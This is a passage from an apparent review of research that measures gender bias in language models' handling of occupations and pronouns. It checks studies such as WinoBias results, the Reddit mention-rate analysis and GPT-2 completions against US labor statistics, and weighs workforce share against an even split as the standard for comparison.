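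The most detailed recent results are for open models of moderate size. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave five models each WinoBias sentence with the two occupations as options, in both orders, and collected ten answers. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracies, is the error rate on anti-stereotypical sentences divided by the error rate on pro-stereotypical ones.

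| Model | Correct, pro (percent) | Correct, anti (percent) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The gap is much smaller in the larger Qwen models, but the ratio hardly changes and is close to the ratios for GPT-3.5 (2.8) and GPT-4 (3.2). All these models make about three or four times as many errors when the right answer goes against the label. The smaller gap seems to come mostly from better sentence comprehension, and much less from a weaker link between gender and occupation.

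Marcuzzi and colleagues also added mistakes typical of people learning English, such as a wrong preposition or verb form. When these affected about 30 percent of the words, the gap for the largest Qwen model rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points, but the ratio of its error rates fell from 3.0 to 2.3 because it also did worse on the pro-stereotypical sentences. In one example, the Mistral model correctly took "him" to mean the housekeeper in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him". With the mistakes added, it chose the carpenter in most of its answers, and one explanation was that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. A test set without such mistakes may therefore understate how much models rely on gender when people's writing contains them.

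*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applies ten short bias tests, based on published designs, to ten larger commercial models. One is a pronoun test modeled on WinoBias, where a positive score means that the answers leaned toward the stereotype. The average score was 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00, GPT-5.2 0.11, Gemini 3 Flash 0.33, Llama 4 Maverick 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.83.

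These scores are good evidence that some widely used models from 2025 and 2026 still lean toward the stereotype, but they don't reliably show which model leans most. Each of the ten tests has only 12 to 40 items, and the sentences are not the original ones. Splitting the pronoun items into halves and comparing the models' scores on each gave a reliability of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect.

The direction of bias also differed between the tests. When the same models chose between two equally qualified job candidates, most favored women, with an average score of −0.37 on a scale where negative values favor women. A model's stereotypical reading of pronouns therefore does not predict how it will act in another task. Nobody appears to have published comparable pronoun results for models released since.

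Researchers still use both sets for other purposes. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared the probabilities that six small open models assigned to "him" and "her" in these sentences with labels that people gave each sentence. The results concern how people see the sentences, and the labels were not based on the table.

### Whether the sentences are in training data

Both test sets have been public since 2018, so current models may have learned the sentences along with the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it likely that OpenAI's models had trained on WinoBias, because the file is in a public code repository and OpenAI is known to use such repositories. Kotek and colleagues suspected the same, so they wrote new sentences. They printed only one of the four versions of each to make the full set less likely to end up in later training data. The survey *Datasets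 for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists memorization as a concern for Winogender but gives no evidence of it.

Nobody seems to have shown that either set is in a particular model's training data. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, but OLMo 3, the model family that Gadhia and colleagues studied, has public training data that a researcher could search for the sentences.

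A model that had memorized the answers would do well on both kinds of sentence, so its gap would shrink even if its associations stayed the same. A small gap could therefore reflect either memorization or weak associations. A large gap is easier to interpret, because memorization would have reduced it. GPT-4 got a quarter of the anti-stereotypical questions wrong, so any exposure to the answers was not enough for it to get those questions right.

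Testing a model on rewritten sentences is a partial check for memorization. Google's FLAN-T5-xxl, a model with published weights, scored 97.5 on Winogender and 88.8 on the repaired set by Gautam and colleagues. Most of the drop came from sentences with "him" and "her" as objects, which Winogender hardly contains. The model was still 96.3 percent accurate on the new sentences where the pronoun is the subject, the form that makes up three-quarters of Winogender. For this model at least, harder grammar explains the lower score better than memorization does. Researchers could test a newer model the same way with freshly written sentences, keeping the pronoun in the same position as in the original set.

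## Gender typicality and how often text mentions gender

The pronoun tests measure how a system handles a job word after training. Ju and colleagues used the table to study the text that such systems learn from, and asked when writers mention a worker's gender. The idea comes from an experiment in which people shown a picture of a single yellow banana never called it "the yellow banana", but those shown a blue one almost always called it "the blue banana". If the same pattern holds for jobs, writers will say "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but leave out the gender of male carpenters and female nurses. Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed something similar when they argued that counting words is misleading.

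Ju and colleagues also tested a rival explanation. Some research in psychology and gender studies suggests that people treat a man as the default person and think of gender mainly as something women have. If so, a job with many women would make writers think of gender, so they would use both "female nurse" and "male nurse" more often than "female carpenter" or "male carpenter".

### Counting gender adjectives

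The researchers used three bodies of text. The largest was about 119 billion words of Reddit comments up to July 2019. The second was the English Wikipedia of April 2023, with 3 billion words. For the third, they prompted Meta's open language model Llama 2 70B with the title and first 256 words of each Wikipedia article and told it to write an article of at least 700 words. This produced another 3 billion words, which let them check whether a model changes the pattern in its source.

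A program then parsed every sentence and looked for "male", "female", "masculine", "feminine", "man", "woman" and "nonbinary" as modifiers of 37 occupation nouns, such as "accountant", "carpenter" and "nurse". The researchers dropped "nonbinary" because it modified these nouns only 101 times on Reddit and 40 times on Wikipedia.

A job's mention rate is the number of times a gender adjective modifies the noun, divided by the number of times the noun occurs. On Reddit, "nurse" occurs 2,355,458 times, 24,441 times with a male adjective and 11,889 times with a female one, a mention rate of 1.54 percent. That is the highest rate on the list, and the lowest is 0.10 percent, for "baker". The rate for all 37 nouns together is about 0.5 percent.

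The denominator of the mention rate probably includes many uses that don't refer to a worker. "Driver" can also mean a piece of software, "editor" can mean a program for writing text, and "Baker" can be a surname. These uses lower a job's mention rate without reflecting how people write about its workers.

### Share of women and genderedness

Ju and colleagues took two measures from the table. The first is the share of women, which they call the femaleness of an occupation. The second, genderedness, is high for any job that one sex dominates, whichever sex it is. It is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

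entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

genderedness = 1 − entropy

Here p is the share of women as a proportion. Entropy is the average surprise, in units called bits, at learning a worker's sex. By the paper's figures, 3.5 percent of carpenters are women, so learning that a carpenter is a woman carries log₂(1 ÷ 0.035) = 4.84 bits of surprise, and learning that one is a man carries 0.05 bits. The average, weighted by how common women and men are in the job, is:

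- Carpenters: 0.035 × 4.84 + 0.965 × 0.05 = 0.22 bits, so genderedness is 0.78.
- Nurses: 0.8809 × 0.18 + 0.1191 × 3.07 = 0.53 bits, so genderedness is 0.47.

| Word | Women (percent) | Entropy (bits) | Genderedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Manager | 40.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Nurse | 88.09 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Secretary | 94.8 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Carpenters and secretaries are at opposite ends of the list by share of women but close in genderedness. Across the 37 jobs, the two measures have a correlation of only about 0.08, so a study can in principle separate their effects. Ju and colleagues reasoned that mention rates would rise with genderedness if the banana explanation were right, and with the share of women if the rival explanation were right.

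### What they found

On Reddit, the rate of gender mentions rose with the share of women in an occupation. The paper's results section gives a correlation of 0.51 for mentions of either gender, 0.50 for female adjectives and 0.45 for male ones. The introduction gives 0.49, 0.50 and 0.42. Recalculating from the counts in the appendix reproduces the figures in the results section, so those in the introduction are probably left over from an earlier draft.

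The correlations between an occupation's genderedness and how often text mentions gender were close to zero, at 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. Ju and colleagues concluded that writers mention gender more when a job has many women, and that they do not omit a job's typical gender the way they omit the typical color of bananas.

The appendix counts don't reproduce these two figures. They give about 0.29 for Reddit and 0.05 for Wikipedia, and the paper does not explain its calculation in enough detail to show why. The difference matters because 37 jobs are few. If they are treated as a random sample, these are the 95 percent intervals:

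| Text and measure | Correlation with mention rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, share of women | 0.51 | 0.22 to 0.72 |
| Reddit, genderedness (as published) | 0.13 | −0.20 to 0.44 |
| Reddit, genderedness (recalculated) | 0.29 | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Wikipedia, share of women | 0.20 | −0.13 to 0.49 |
| Wikipedia, genderedness (as published) | −0.12 | −0.43 to 0.21 |

On Reddit, mention rates correlate positively with the share of women in an occupation (0.51). The recalculated correlation with genderedness is 0.29, but the gap is only about one standard error, so these data can't establish that the share of women predicts mention rates better than genderedness does. Without "nurse" and "hairdresser", which have the highest mention rates, the correlation with the share of women falls to 0.39.

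The effect was weak on Wikipedia and weaker in the Llama 2 text. Ju and colleagues suggest that the reason could be the size of the text or its style, since Wikipedia's rules discourage subjective or unnecessary adjectives. Size seems to be a large part of the reason, because Wikipedia has about 19,000 gender mentions for all 37 words, compared with about 346,000 on Reddit. It has only 12 for "receptionist", 11 for "mover" and 7 for "salesperson", so the mention rates of those words are mostly noise.

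Llama 2 did raise the share of gender mentions that use "female" or a synonym, from 73 percent in the original Wikipedia articles to 83 percent in the rewritten ones. Much of the increase comes from the word "writer", for which the model used a female adjective 11,335 times and a male one 323 times. Without that word, the share still rises from 70 to 76 percent.

### Whether genderedness tests the banana idea

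The paper's argument against the banana idea relies on a prediction that seems wrong. If writers mention gender when it is unusual, mention rates should fall as jobs become more gendered, because fewer workers belong to the minority sex. Suppose writers add a gender adjective for 5 percent of the workers who belong to the minority sex in their job and 0.5 percent of the rest. The mention rate would be 0.7 percent for carpenters and 2.3 percent for managers, because a much larger share of managers belong to the minority sex.

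If writers mentioned gender in proportion to how surprising it is, a job's mention rate would be proportional to its average surprise, which is the entropy of its gender split. Genderedness is 1 minus entropy, so its correlation with mention rate would be −1. The observed correlations are not strongly negative, so writers don't follow this rule exactly. But a correlation near zero is not evidence against the broader idea that writers mention a worker's gender more often when it is unusual for the job.

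A better test compares how often female adjectives describe women with how often male adjectives describe men in the same job. This requires assuming what share of the carpenters mentioned on Reddit are women, and Ju and colleagues already assume that the table gives the right share. If 3.5 percent of the 278,880 uses of "carpenter" refer to women, there are about 9,800 references to women and 269,000 to men. Female adjectives occur 315 times, or 32 per thousand references to women, and male adjectives occur 454 times, or 1.7 per thousand references to men. The next table repeats the calculation for other words.

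| Word | Women in the workforce (percent) | Female adjectives per 1,000 references to women | Male adjectives per 1,000 references to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 3.5 | 32 | 1.7 |
| CEO | 29.2 | 24 | 4.5 |
| Manager | 40.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Teacher | 73.3 | 7.2 | 23 |
| Nurse | 88.09 | 5.7 | 87 |
| Hairdresser | 93.1 | 6.9 | 103 |

In 35 of the 37 jobs, writers mark the minority sex more often than the majority sex, much as they would mention that a banana is blue. The exceptions are "janitor" and "writer". Writers mark a woman's gender 19 times as often as a man's when they write about carpenters, and a man's 15 times as often as a woman's when they write about nurses.

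For jobs held mostly by one sex, this result would hold even if the assumption about Reddit were quite far off. For the difference to disappear, women would have to make up 41 percent of the carpenters that people write about on Reddit, and only 33 percent of the nurses. The result depends more on the assumption for jobs near an even split, such as managers.

The calculation also supports part of what Ju and colleagues found. Men in nursing get a gender adjective more often than women in carpentry (87 per thousand against 32), so the effect is not symmetrical. Both explanations can be partly true, since writers may mark the unusual gender in most jobs and also pay more attention to gender in jobs with many women.

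Some mentions of gender do not describe a particular worker. Ju and colleagues read 80 Reddit threads, 20 each for "female carpenter", "male carpenter", "female nurse" and "male nurse". They judged 70 percent of the "female nurse" threads offensive or inappropriate, against 40 percent for "male carpenter". They found that 80 percent of the "female carpenter" threads discussed gender in the job, against 30 percent for "male carpenter". With 20 threads per phrase, each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points. A high mention rate can therefore come from sexual remarks or arguments about who does the job, as well as from surprise at meeting a female carpenter.

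### The table as the distribution behind the text

When a writer says only "the carpenter", the text has no gender adjective to count. Ju and colleagues used the table to fill this gap. They assumed that both sources reflect a single distribution, with the table giving the correct overall number of women and men in each job and the text giving the correct split between them when gender is mentioned. Subtracting the mentions from the overall numbers leaves the cases where gender isn't mentioned.

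Their equation 2 does the subtraction. G is gender, J is the job, M = 0 is a mention and M = 1 is no mention:

P(G, J, M = 1) = [P(G, J) − P(G, J, M = 0)] ÷ P(M = 1)

This equation is wrong as printed. The overall probability is the sum of the cases with and without a mention, so the subtraction alone gives the left-hand side. Dividing by P(M = 1) turns it into a conditional probability, the chance of a gender and a job given no mention. The next equation multiplies a conditional probability by P(M), which would undo the division, so the left-hand side is probably just mislabeled. Even if the researchers had used the equation as printed, the effect would be small, because about 99.5 percent of the job words on Reddit have no gender adjective, and dividing by 0.995 changes a number by half a percent.

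The subtraction has a more serious problem. The table weights jobs by how many people do them, but a text weights them by how often people write about them. The 2022 table has about 40 nurses for every editor, while Wikipedia uses the word "editor" four times as often as "nurse". Combining the two sources as if they described the same population can therefore distort the result for editors. Ju and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that occupations such as "author" are overrepresented in Wikipedia.

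This step doesn't affect the correlations with the share of women, which need only the counts and the table's percentages. It does affect the paper's other main quantity, mutual information, which here measures how much knowing a worker's gender helps predict whether the writer will mention it. Ju and colleagues used mutual information to reject the possibility that gender mentions are unrelated to a job's gender balance.

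Some of the published mutual information values are impossibly large. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. The mention rate for "hairdresser" on Reddit is 1.35 percent, which limits mutual information to about 0.10 bits, but the paper lists 0.12. For "housekeeper" the limit is about 0.07 bits, and the paper lists 0.099. A mistake in the calculation or the printed list would explain this, so the mutual information values are weak evidence.

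Ju and colleagues also doubted that workforce shares match how people perceive jobs, so they grouped the jobs a second way, by whether each job word's embedding was closer in cosine similarity to "female", "feminine" and "woman" or to "male", "masculine" and "man". These groups were similar but not identical to those from the table. On Reddit, the average mutual information was 0.0187 bits for jobs in the female group and 0.0026 bits for those in the male group.

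This grouping measures perception only indirectly, because embeddings reflect gender typicality in text. If writers often put "female" next to a job word, that can move the word's vector toward "female", so the method may partly sort jobs by the mentions it is supposed to explain. Asking people in questionnaires how female or male they think each job is would avoid this circularity.

### The year behind the paper's figures

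The 2023 averages that Ju and colleagues cite were not yet out in the fall of 2023, when they presumably read the page. Marketplace's radio item *Many jobs still have demographically skewed workforces, new data shows* reported on 14 February 2024 that the 2023 data had just come out.

The archived tables confirm that the paper's figures are for 2022. The next table compares the paper's figures with those in three annual Bureau of Labor Statistics tables. For "nurse", the annual figures combine registered nurses, nurse practitioners and licensed practical nurses, weighted by employment.

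| Word | Ju and colleagues | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88.09 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Hairdresser | 93.1 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Cashier | 71.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| Editor | 66.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| Writer | 57.3 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| Janitor | 40.2 | 37.2 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| Sheriff (police officers) | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 12.7 |

Every figure matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2022, and none matches the tables for 2019 or 2021. In the 2022 table, the 42.0 percent given for "cleaner" is the share of women in the whole group of building and grounds cleaning and maintenance occupations.

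The wrong year makes little difference to the paper's correlations, because women's shares of the listed jobs run from 3.5 to 94.8 percent and most move by only a few points between editions. For Reddit, an edition earlier than 2022 or 2023 would arguably fit the text better, since the comments stop in July 2019. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2019, 63.5 percent of writers are women, six points more than in the paper.

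The wrong date could cause more trouble for someone who reuses the list. A researcher who took 57.3 percent as the 2023 figure for writers and compared it with the 2022 table would be comparing an estimate with itself, and might conclude that the share was stable. The web address that Ju and colleagues cite always leads to the latest edition, so the data are identified by the year printed at the top of the table rather than by the date of access.

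## Occupations and pronouns generated by GPT-2 and later models

Ju and colleagues counted gender words mostly in text that people had written. Researchers can also have a language model finish sentences and count the jobs or pronouns it writes. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) did this in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and compared the results with the 2019 table. They chose the smallest version because it was the most downloaded text-generating model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

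### How completions became occupation counts

The basic prompts were "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". Other prompts added one of four ethnicities, five religions, two sexualities or two political leanings, as in "The Black woman works as a". GPT-2 completed each of these 28 prompts 7,000 times. It also completed prompts with 200 popular first names, such as "Karima works as a", 1,000 times each, which brought the total to 396,000 completions.

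A program that recognizes names and titles then picked out the jobs. It found none in 10.6 percent of the sentences from the 28 prompts and 19.6 percent of those with first names, partly because it missed titles such as "maintenance man". Kirk and colleagues dropped these sentences and counted both jobs when a sentence named two.

"Bias Out-of-the-Box" took the 50 jobs that GPT-2 named most often and matched 44 of them to the table. It left out "clerk", for example, because the word could mean 25 different jobs. For "teacher", it merged four rows but omitted secondary school teachers. In the 2025 table, that omission would raise the share of women among teachers from 74.0 to 76.5 percent.

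### Women among nurses and nurses among women

These prompts state the worker's gender and leave the job to GPT-2, so the counts give the percentage of women who are nurses. The table gives the percentage of nurses who are women, which is a very different number. In 2025:

- Women among nurses: 87.3 percent of the 3.528 million registered nurses, or 3.080 million people.
- Nurses among women: 3.080 million of the 76.931 million employed women, or 4.0 percent.
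- Nurses among men: 0.448 million of the 86.562 million employed men, or 0.5 percent.

Bayes' rule turns one kind of percentage into the other. P(nurse | woman) means the probability that someone is a nurse, given that she is a woman:

P(nurse | woman) = P(woman | nurse) × P(nurse) ÷ P(woman)

Registered nurses are 2.16 percent of all workers and women are 47.1 percent, so the result is 0.873 × 0.0216 ÷ 0.471 = 0.040. Going the other way also requires the figure for men:

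P(woman | nurse) = P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) ÷ [P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) + P(nurse | man) × P(man)]

A model can greatly overstate the share of women who are nurses and still come close on the share of nurses who are women. GPT-2 assigned nursing to 11 percent of women, nearly three times the real figure. If it also assigned nursing to 2 percent of men (an invented number), the second formula would give 83 percent women among its nurses, slightly below the 87.3 percent in the table.

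A study can use the table's percentages directly if its prompts name a job and it counts the pronouns or characters generated. If the prompts name a gender and the study counts jobs, it has to convert either the table's figures or the model's.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted GPT-2's figures to match the makeup of the workforce. Half of their basic prompts were about women, but women were 47 percent of the workforce, so they multiplied the figures for women by 0.94 and those for men by 1.06. The prompts that included ethnicity covered eight groups equally, so the factors ran from 0.24 for Asian women to 3.29 for White men. The printed formula does not then rescale the shares of women and men to add up to 100 percent. If the researchers did not rescale them, a job that went to women in 90 percent of GPT-2's completions would come out at 84.6 percent women instead of 88.9.

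The share of a group that does a job is easy to confuse with the share of the job's workers who belong to that group. Kirk and colleagues report that GPT-2 underestimates the share of Hispanic women who work in cleaning jobs by 34 percentage points. They also report that only about 5 percent of Hispanic women in the US have such jobs, so the 34-point gap must refer to the share of these cleaners who are Hispanic women. GPT-2 made 7 percent of Hispanic women maids, which is slightly too many.

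### Where GPT-2 was more and less skewed than the workforce

Individual jobs were less segregated by sex in GPT-2's output than they are in the workforce. In jobs where women make up less than 25 percent of workers, GPT-2's share of women was 8.7 points too high on average. In jobs where they make up more than 75 percent, it was 6.5 points too low, though the missing step in the formula could account for a good part of that. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2's share of women was too low, and social workers, where it was too high.

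Kirk and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain many exceptional cases, such as male nurses. This fits the Reddit counts, in which writers usually marked a worker's gender more often when it was unusual for the job.

The fit, measured with Kendall's tau, was 0.628 for women overall, so GPT-2 and the table agreed on which job had more women for about 81 percent of all pairs of jobs. The last column below gives the square root of the reported mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

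| Group | Kendall's tau | Mean squared error | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.628 | 0.0238 | 15 |
| White women | 0.664 | 0.0182 | 13 |
| Hispanic women | 0.521 | 0.0049 | 7 |
| Black women | 0.498 | 0.0013 | 4 |
| Asian women | 0.428 | 0.0004 | 2 |

Kirk and colleagues took the low errors as a sign of accuracy, especially for Asian and Black workers. But Asian women are only about 3 percent of the workforce, so almost any low estimate will be within a few points of the true share. Tau is a better measure here, and it is lowest for Asian women.

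The reference for these groups is also approximate. The table does not combine sex with ethnicity, so the researchers assumed that women's share is the same in every ethnic group. In the 2025 table, women are 87.3 percent of registered nurses and Black people are 16.0 percent, so this assumption would make Black women 14.0 percent, whatever women's actual share of Black nurses is.

GPT-2's completions were concentrated in fewer jobs than the US workforce is. Eight jobs made up half of the completions for women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs for women, led by waitress at 14 percent, made up 41 percent of their completions, while the top five jobs of American women cover 17 percent. For men, the top five jobs made up 24 percent of completions and 14 percent of the workforce. (The paper's text gives the workforce figure as 10 percent, but the five listed shares add up to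 14.) XLNet, the second most downloaded model, concentrated women's jobs even more, with 54 percent in the top five.

These patterns depended partly on the prompt's wording. When the prompt contained a first name instead of "man" or "woman", the most common jobs for both sexes included writer, consultant and journalist, and "waitress" disappeared from the women's top five.

### Three ways of asking for a pronoun

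Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording directly. They named the occupation and left the gender to the model, so their results compare directly with the table. They wrote 20 sentences, such as "The cashier received compliments for her friendly demeanor", and filled each with 45 occupations, which made 900 sentences. Four models answered each sentence five times in each of three formats:

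- Masked pronoun: the model fills in a pronoun that the researchers have hidden.
- Sentence pair: the model sees the sentence with "his" and with "her" and picks the likelier version.
- Completion: the sentence stops before the pronoun, and the model supplies it.

The instructions did not allow "they". In a fourth test, the model listed ten first names for someone in the occupation, and the researchers sorted the names by gender.

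For each model and format, they fitted a straight line:

model's share of women = intercept + slope × share of women in the table

A model that matched the workforce would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Each cell below gives the slope and, in parentheses, the percentage of women the line implies for an occupation whose workforce is half women.

| Model | Masked pronoun | Sentence pair | Completion | First names |
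|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 (20) | 0.43 (77) | 0.79 (25) | 0.42 (46) |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 (38) | 0.33 (85) | 0.75 (40) | 0.35 (37) |
| PaLM 2 Text Bison | 0.99 (40) | 0.49 (76) | 0.90 (43) | 0.59 (43) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.79 (29) | 0.33 (70) | 0.69 (35) | 0.52 (46) |

For such an occupation, GPT-4 chose a female pronoun about 20 percent of the time when it filled in a hidden word and 77 percent of the time when it compared two sentences. The gap between formats within a model was 36 to 57 percentage points, compared with 9 to 19 points between models within a format. This supports Döll and colleagues' conclusion that the format mattered more than the choice of model. All four models favored female pronouns in the sentence pairs and male pronouns in the other formats.

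Döll and colleagues also concluded that completion correlated most strongly with the workforce. But they published slopes and intercepts, not correlation coefficients, and a slope does not show how closely the points follow the line. For three of the four models, the slope was closer to 1 with the masked pronoun.

Another problem is that they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, almost to zero. At that setting a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. When Kirk and colleagues lowered GPT-2's temperature from 1 to 0.1, the number of different jobs in 1,000 completions for women fell from 250 to 2. Similarly, a model that gives "she" a probability of 60 percent would write "she" almost every time.

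The five repetitions therefore add little information, and the results depend mostly on how many of the 20 sentences make "she" the more likely pronoun. If the occupations were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent women, a model that always chose the majority sex would have a slope of 1.5. PaLM 2's slope of 0.99 is therefore not good evidence that its underlying probabilities match the workforce. Döll and colleagues recommend that future studies look at the probabilities.

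The lists of names were closer to an even split, but a model can easily balance its list when asked for ten names at once. The paper's example reply for a cashier strictly alternates between women's and men's names, although 68.5 percent of cashiers are women. The researchers also counted each unisex name as half female and half male. Because 66 percent of the names GPT-4o gave designers were unisex, its share of women for that job had to fall between 33 and 67 percent.

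### Examples in the prompt as a correction

If wording can change a model's share of women by 50 points, it might also bring a model closer to the table. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (Gorti, Chadha and Gaur, 2024) proposed reducing bias with examples based on US labor data. The researchers used the data only to choose which stereotypes to include, and the prompts they print contain example sentences but no percentages. One prompt tells the model to avoid sentences such as "The Indian man works as a software engineer" and to follow ones such as "The black woman works as a software engineer".

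Examples like these push a model away from stereotypes but not toward any particular share of women. Women are 20.3 percent of software developers, so a model that followed the examples closely could easily overrepresent them.

The researchers measured bias with multiple-choice questions, such as which of three jobs would best suit a white Jewish woman. The correct answer was always "cannot determine". The score was:

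bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (number of stereotyped answers ÷ m) − 1]

They define m as the number of "cannot determine" answers. The formula doesn't include the labor data, so a model whose job choices matched the workforce exactly would get every question wrong. These are the scores without examples and with 32 of them:

| Model | No examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 1.00 | 0.13 |
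| GPT-Neo | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gorti and colleagues report an average reduction of 65 percent. The scores above imply a reduction of about 80 percent for the seven models that started above zero, and the paper does not show how the researchers calculated the 65 percent figure.

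The scores have bigger problems. GPT-4o Mini answered "cannot determine" 90 percent of the time when given no examples, so its accuracy was 0.9 and its score could not have been higher than 0.1, but the paper lists 0.93. The printed prompts with examples also ask the model to complete a sentence, with no "cannot determine" option, so the scores with and without examples may come from different tasks. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that the examples worked.

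In a separate comparison, Gorti and colleagues compared the percentage of women to whom a model gave an occupation with the percentage of workers in that occupation who are women in the labor data. These percentages measure different things, so they would differ even if the model matched the labor data perfectly. For nurses, the first would be 4.0 percent and the second 87.3 percent.

They did not test whether the effect lasts once the examples are gone. It probably would not, because a prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Later work also suggests that prompting has a limited effect. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its measured bias, but that its pattern of bias across occupations still correlated with the pre-trained model's at 0.97 or higher. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language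 Models* (2025) calls such methods superficial and their results inconsistent across settings.

A proper test of correcting a model toward the table would measure how far its output is from the table's percentages when the prompt includes them, when it doesn't, and for occupations that the prompt did not mention. A developer who only needs stories with the right proportions can have a program choose each character's gender. For each story about a nurse, the program would pick "woman" with a probability of 87.3 percent and put the result in the prompt. This would match the table's shares without changing the model's associations. Neither method addresses whether a model should match the workforce.

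### Results from 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced GPT-2 and the models that Döll and colleagues tested, so those figures describe only older models. More recent studies still find gendered jobs and pronouns in generated text, but few compare individual occupations with the table.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the jobs Llama 3.1 70B gave most often to men and to women. The model made software engineers of 44 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. In the 2025 table, software developers are 2.1 percent of employed men and 0.6 percent of employed women, so the job was about 20 times as common in the model's output as in the table. But if women are 47.1 percent of workers, Bayes' rule gives a 17 percent share of women among the model's software engineers, close to the table's 20.3 percent.

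For teachers, the same calculation gives 53 percent women, well below the 74 percent in the table. All the percentages in the list are multiples of two, which suggests only 50 answers per group. The 10 percent for women would then be five answers, and the estimate of 17 percent could easily be off by more than 10 points.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) uses first-name prompts like those of Kirk and colleagues to test Apertus-8B-Base, an open model without post-training. The model completed sentences about what a named graduate "wants to become". Common continuations for women's names included "nurse" and "teacher", while those for men's names included "soccer player" and "musician". "Lawyer" leaned toward women's names, by 60.2 to 39.8 percent. The paper compares only men's and women's names, so it does not show whether the model exaggerates the differences between men and women in the workforce.

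*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) examines the pronouns that 22 models use for 80 occupations, 40 of them female-oriented and 40 male-oriented based on BLS data. The models' pronouns generally followed this division. No model used a newer pronoun, such as "xe", unless the prompt already contained it.

Newer models do not all skew toward the same gender. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), 97.9 percent of the nurses that GPT-4o invented were women, compared with 85.8 percent for GPT-5, which is close to the table's figure. Gadhia and colleagues found too many women in most occupations when they asked models for stories, whereas models skewed toward men in three of the four tests by Döll and colleagues. These studies used different models and different wording, so the change in direction can't be attributed to either alone.

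## The workforce, people's stereotypes and an even split as rival standards

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a registered nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 70 of them. Women are 87.3 percent of registered nurses in the 2025 table, so the stories have about 17 too few women if they should match the workforce, and 20 too many if they should be evenly split. A researcher could also ask people what percentage of nurses they think are women and compare the stories with their answers. If the answers averaged 70 percent, the stories would match them exactly.

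### The case for each standard

The main argument for using the workforce as the standard is accuracy. Stories and chatbot answers give readers an impression of who does which job, and a model that matches the table gives a true one. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) argue in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* that official figures offer a reliable ground truth, since a realistic description of society already contains gender disparities. The main objection is that these disparities partly come from unequal treatment. If few girls become carpenters because they rarely see or read about a female carpenter, a model that makes 3 percent of its carpenters women helps keep the number low.

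An even split avoids that problem. It also needs no statistics, works the same way in every country and gives women and men an equal chance of reading about someone like themselves. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, counts a model as unbiased if its output mentions women and men at equal rates. The score is the distance between women's share of the mentions and one half, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The main objection is again accuracy, since a model that made half its nurses men would show nearly four times the proportion of male nurses found in the US workforce.

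An even split in the total can also hide stereotypes. If a model wrote as many stories about carpenters as about nurses, and made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman, its total would be perfectly even. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* has a separate measure for such associations. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, avoid the problem by scoring each category separately and averaging:

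skew = average of |2p − 1|

Here p is the proportion of people in a category, such as a profession, to whom the model gives female names. A model that matched the 2025 table exactly would score 0.75 for nurses and 0.94 for carpenters, out of a maximum of 1. Kalhor and Bahrak accept that real-world proportions may be appropriate in some contexts, but they designed the index to detect the associations a model makes when a prompt gives no information about gender.

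People's beliefs are useful as a reference, though few researchers see matching them as a goal in itself. Beliefs cover words such as "homemaker" that have no row in the table, and people can rate the exact word that appears in a prompt. The objection is that beliefs can be wrong, and a model that matches them spreads the error.

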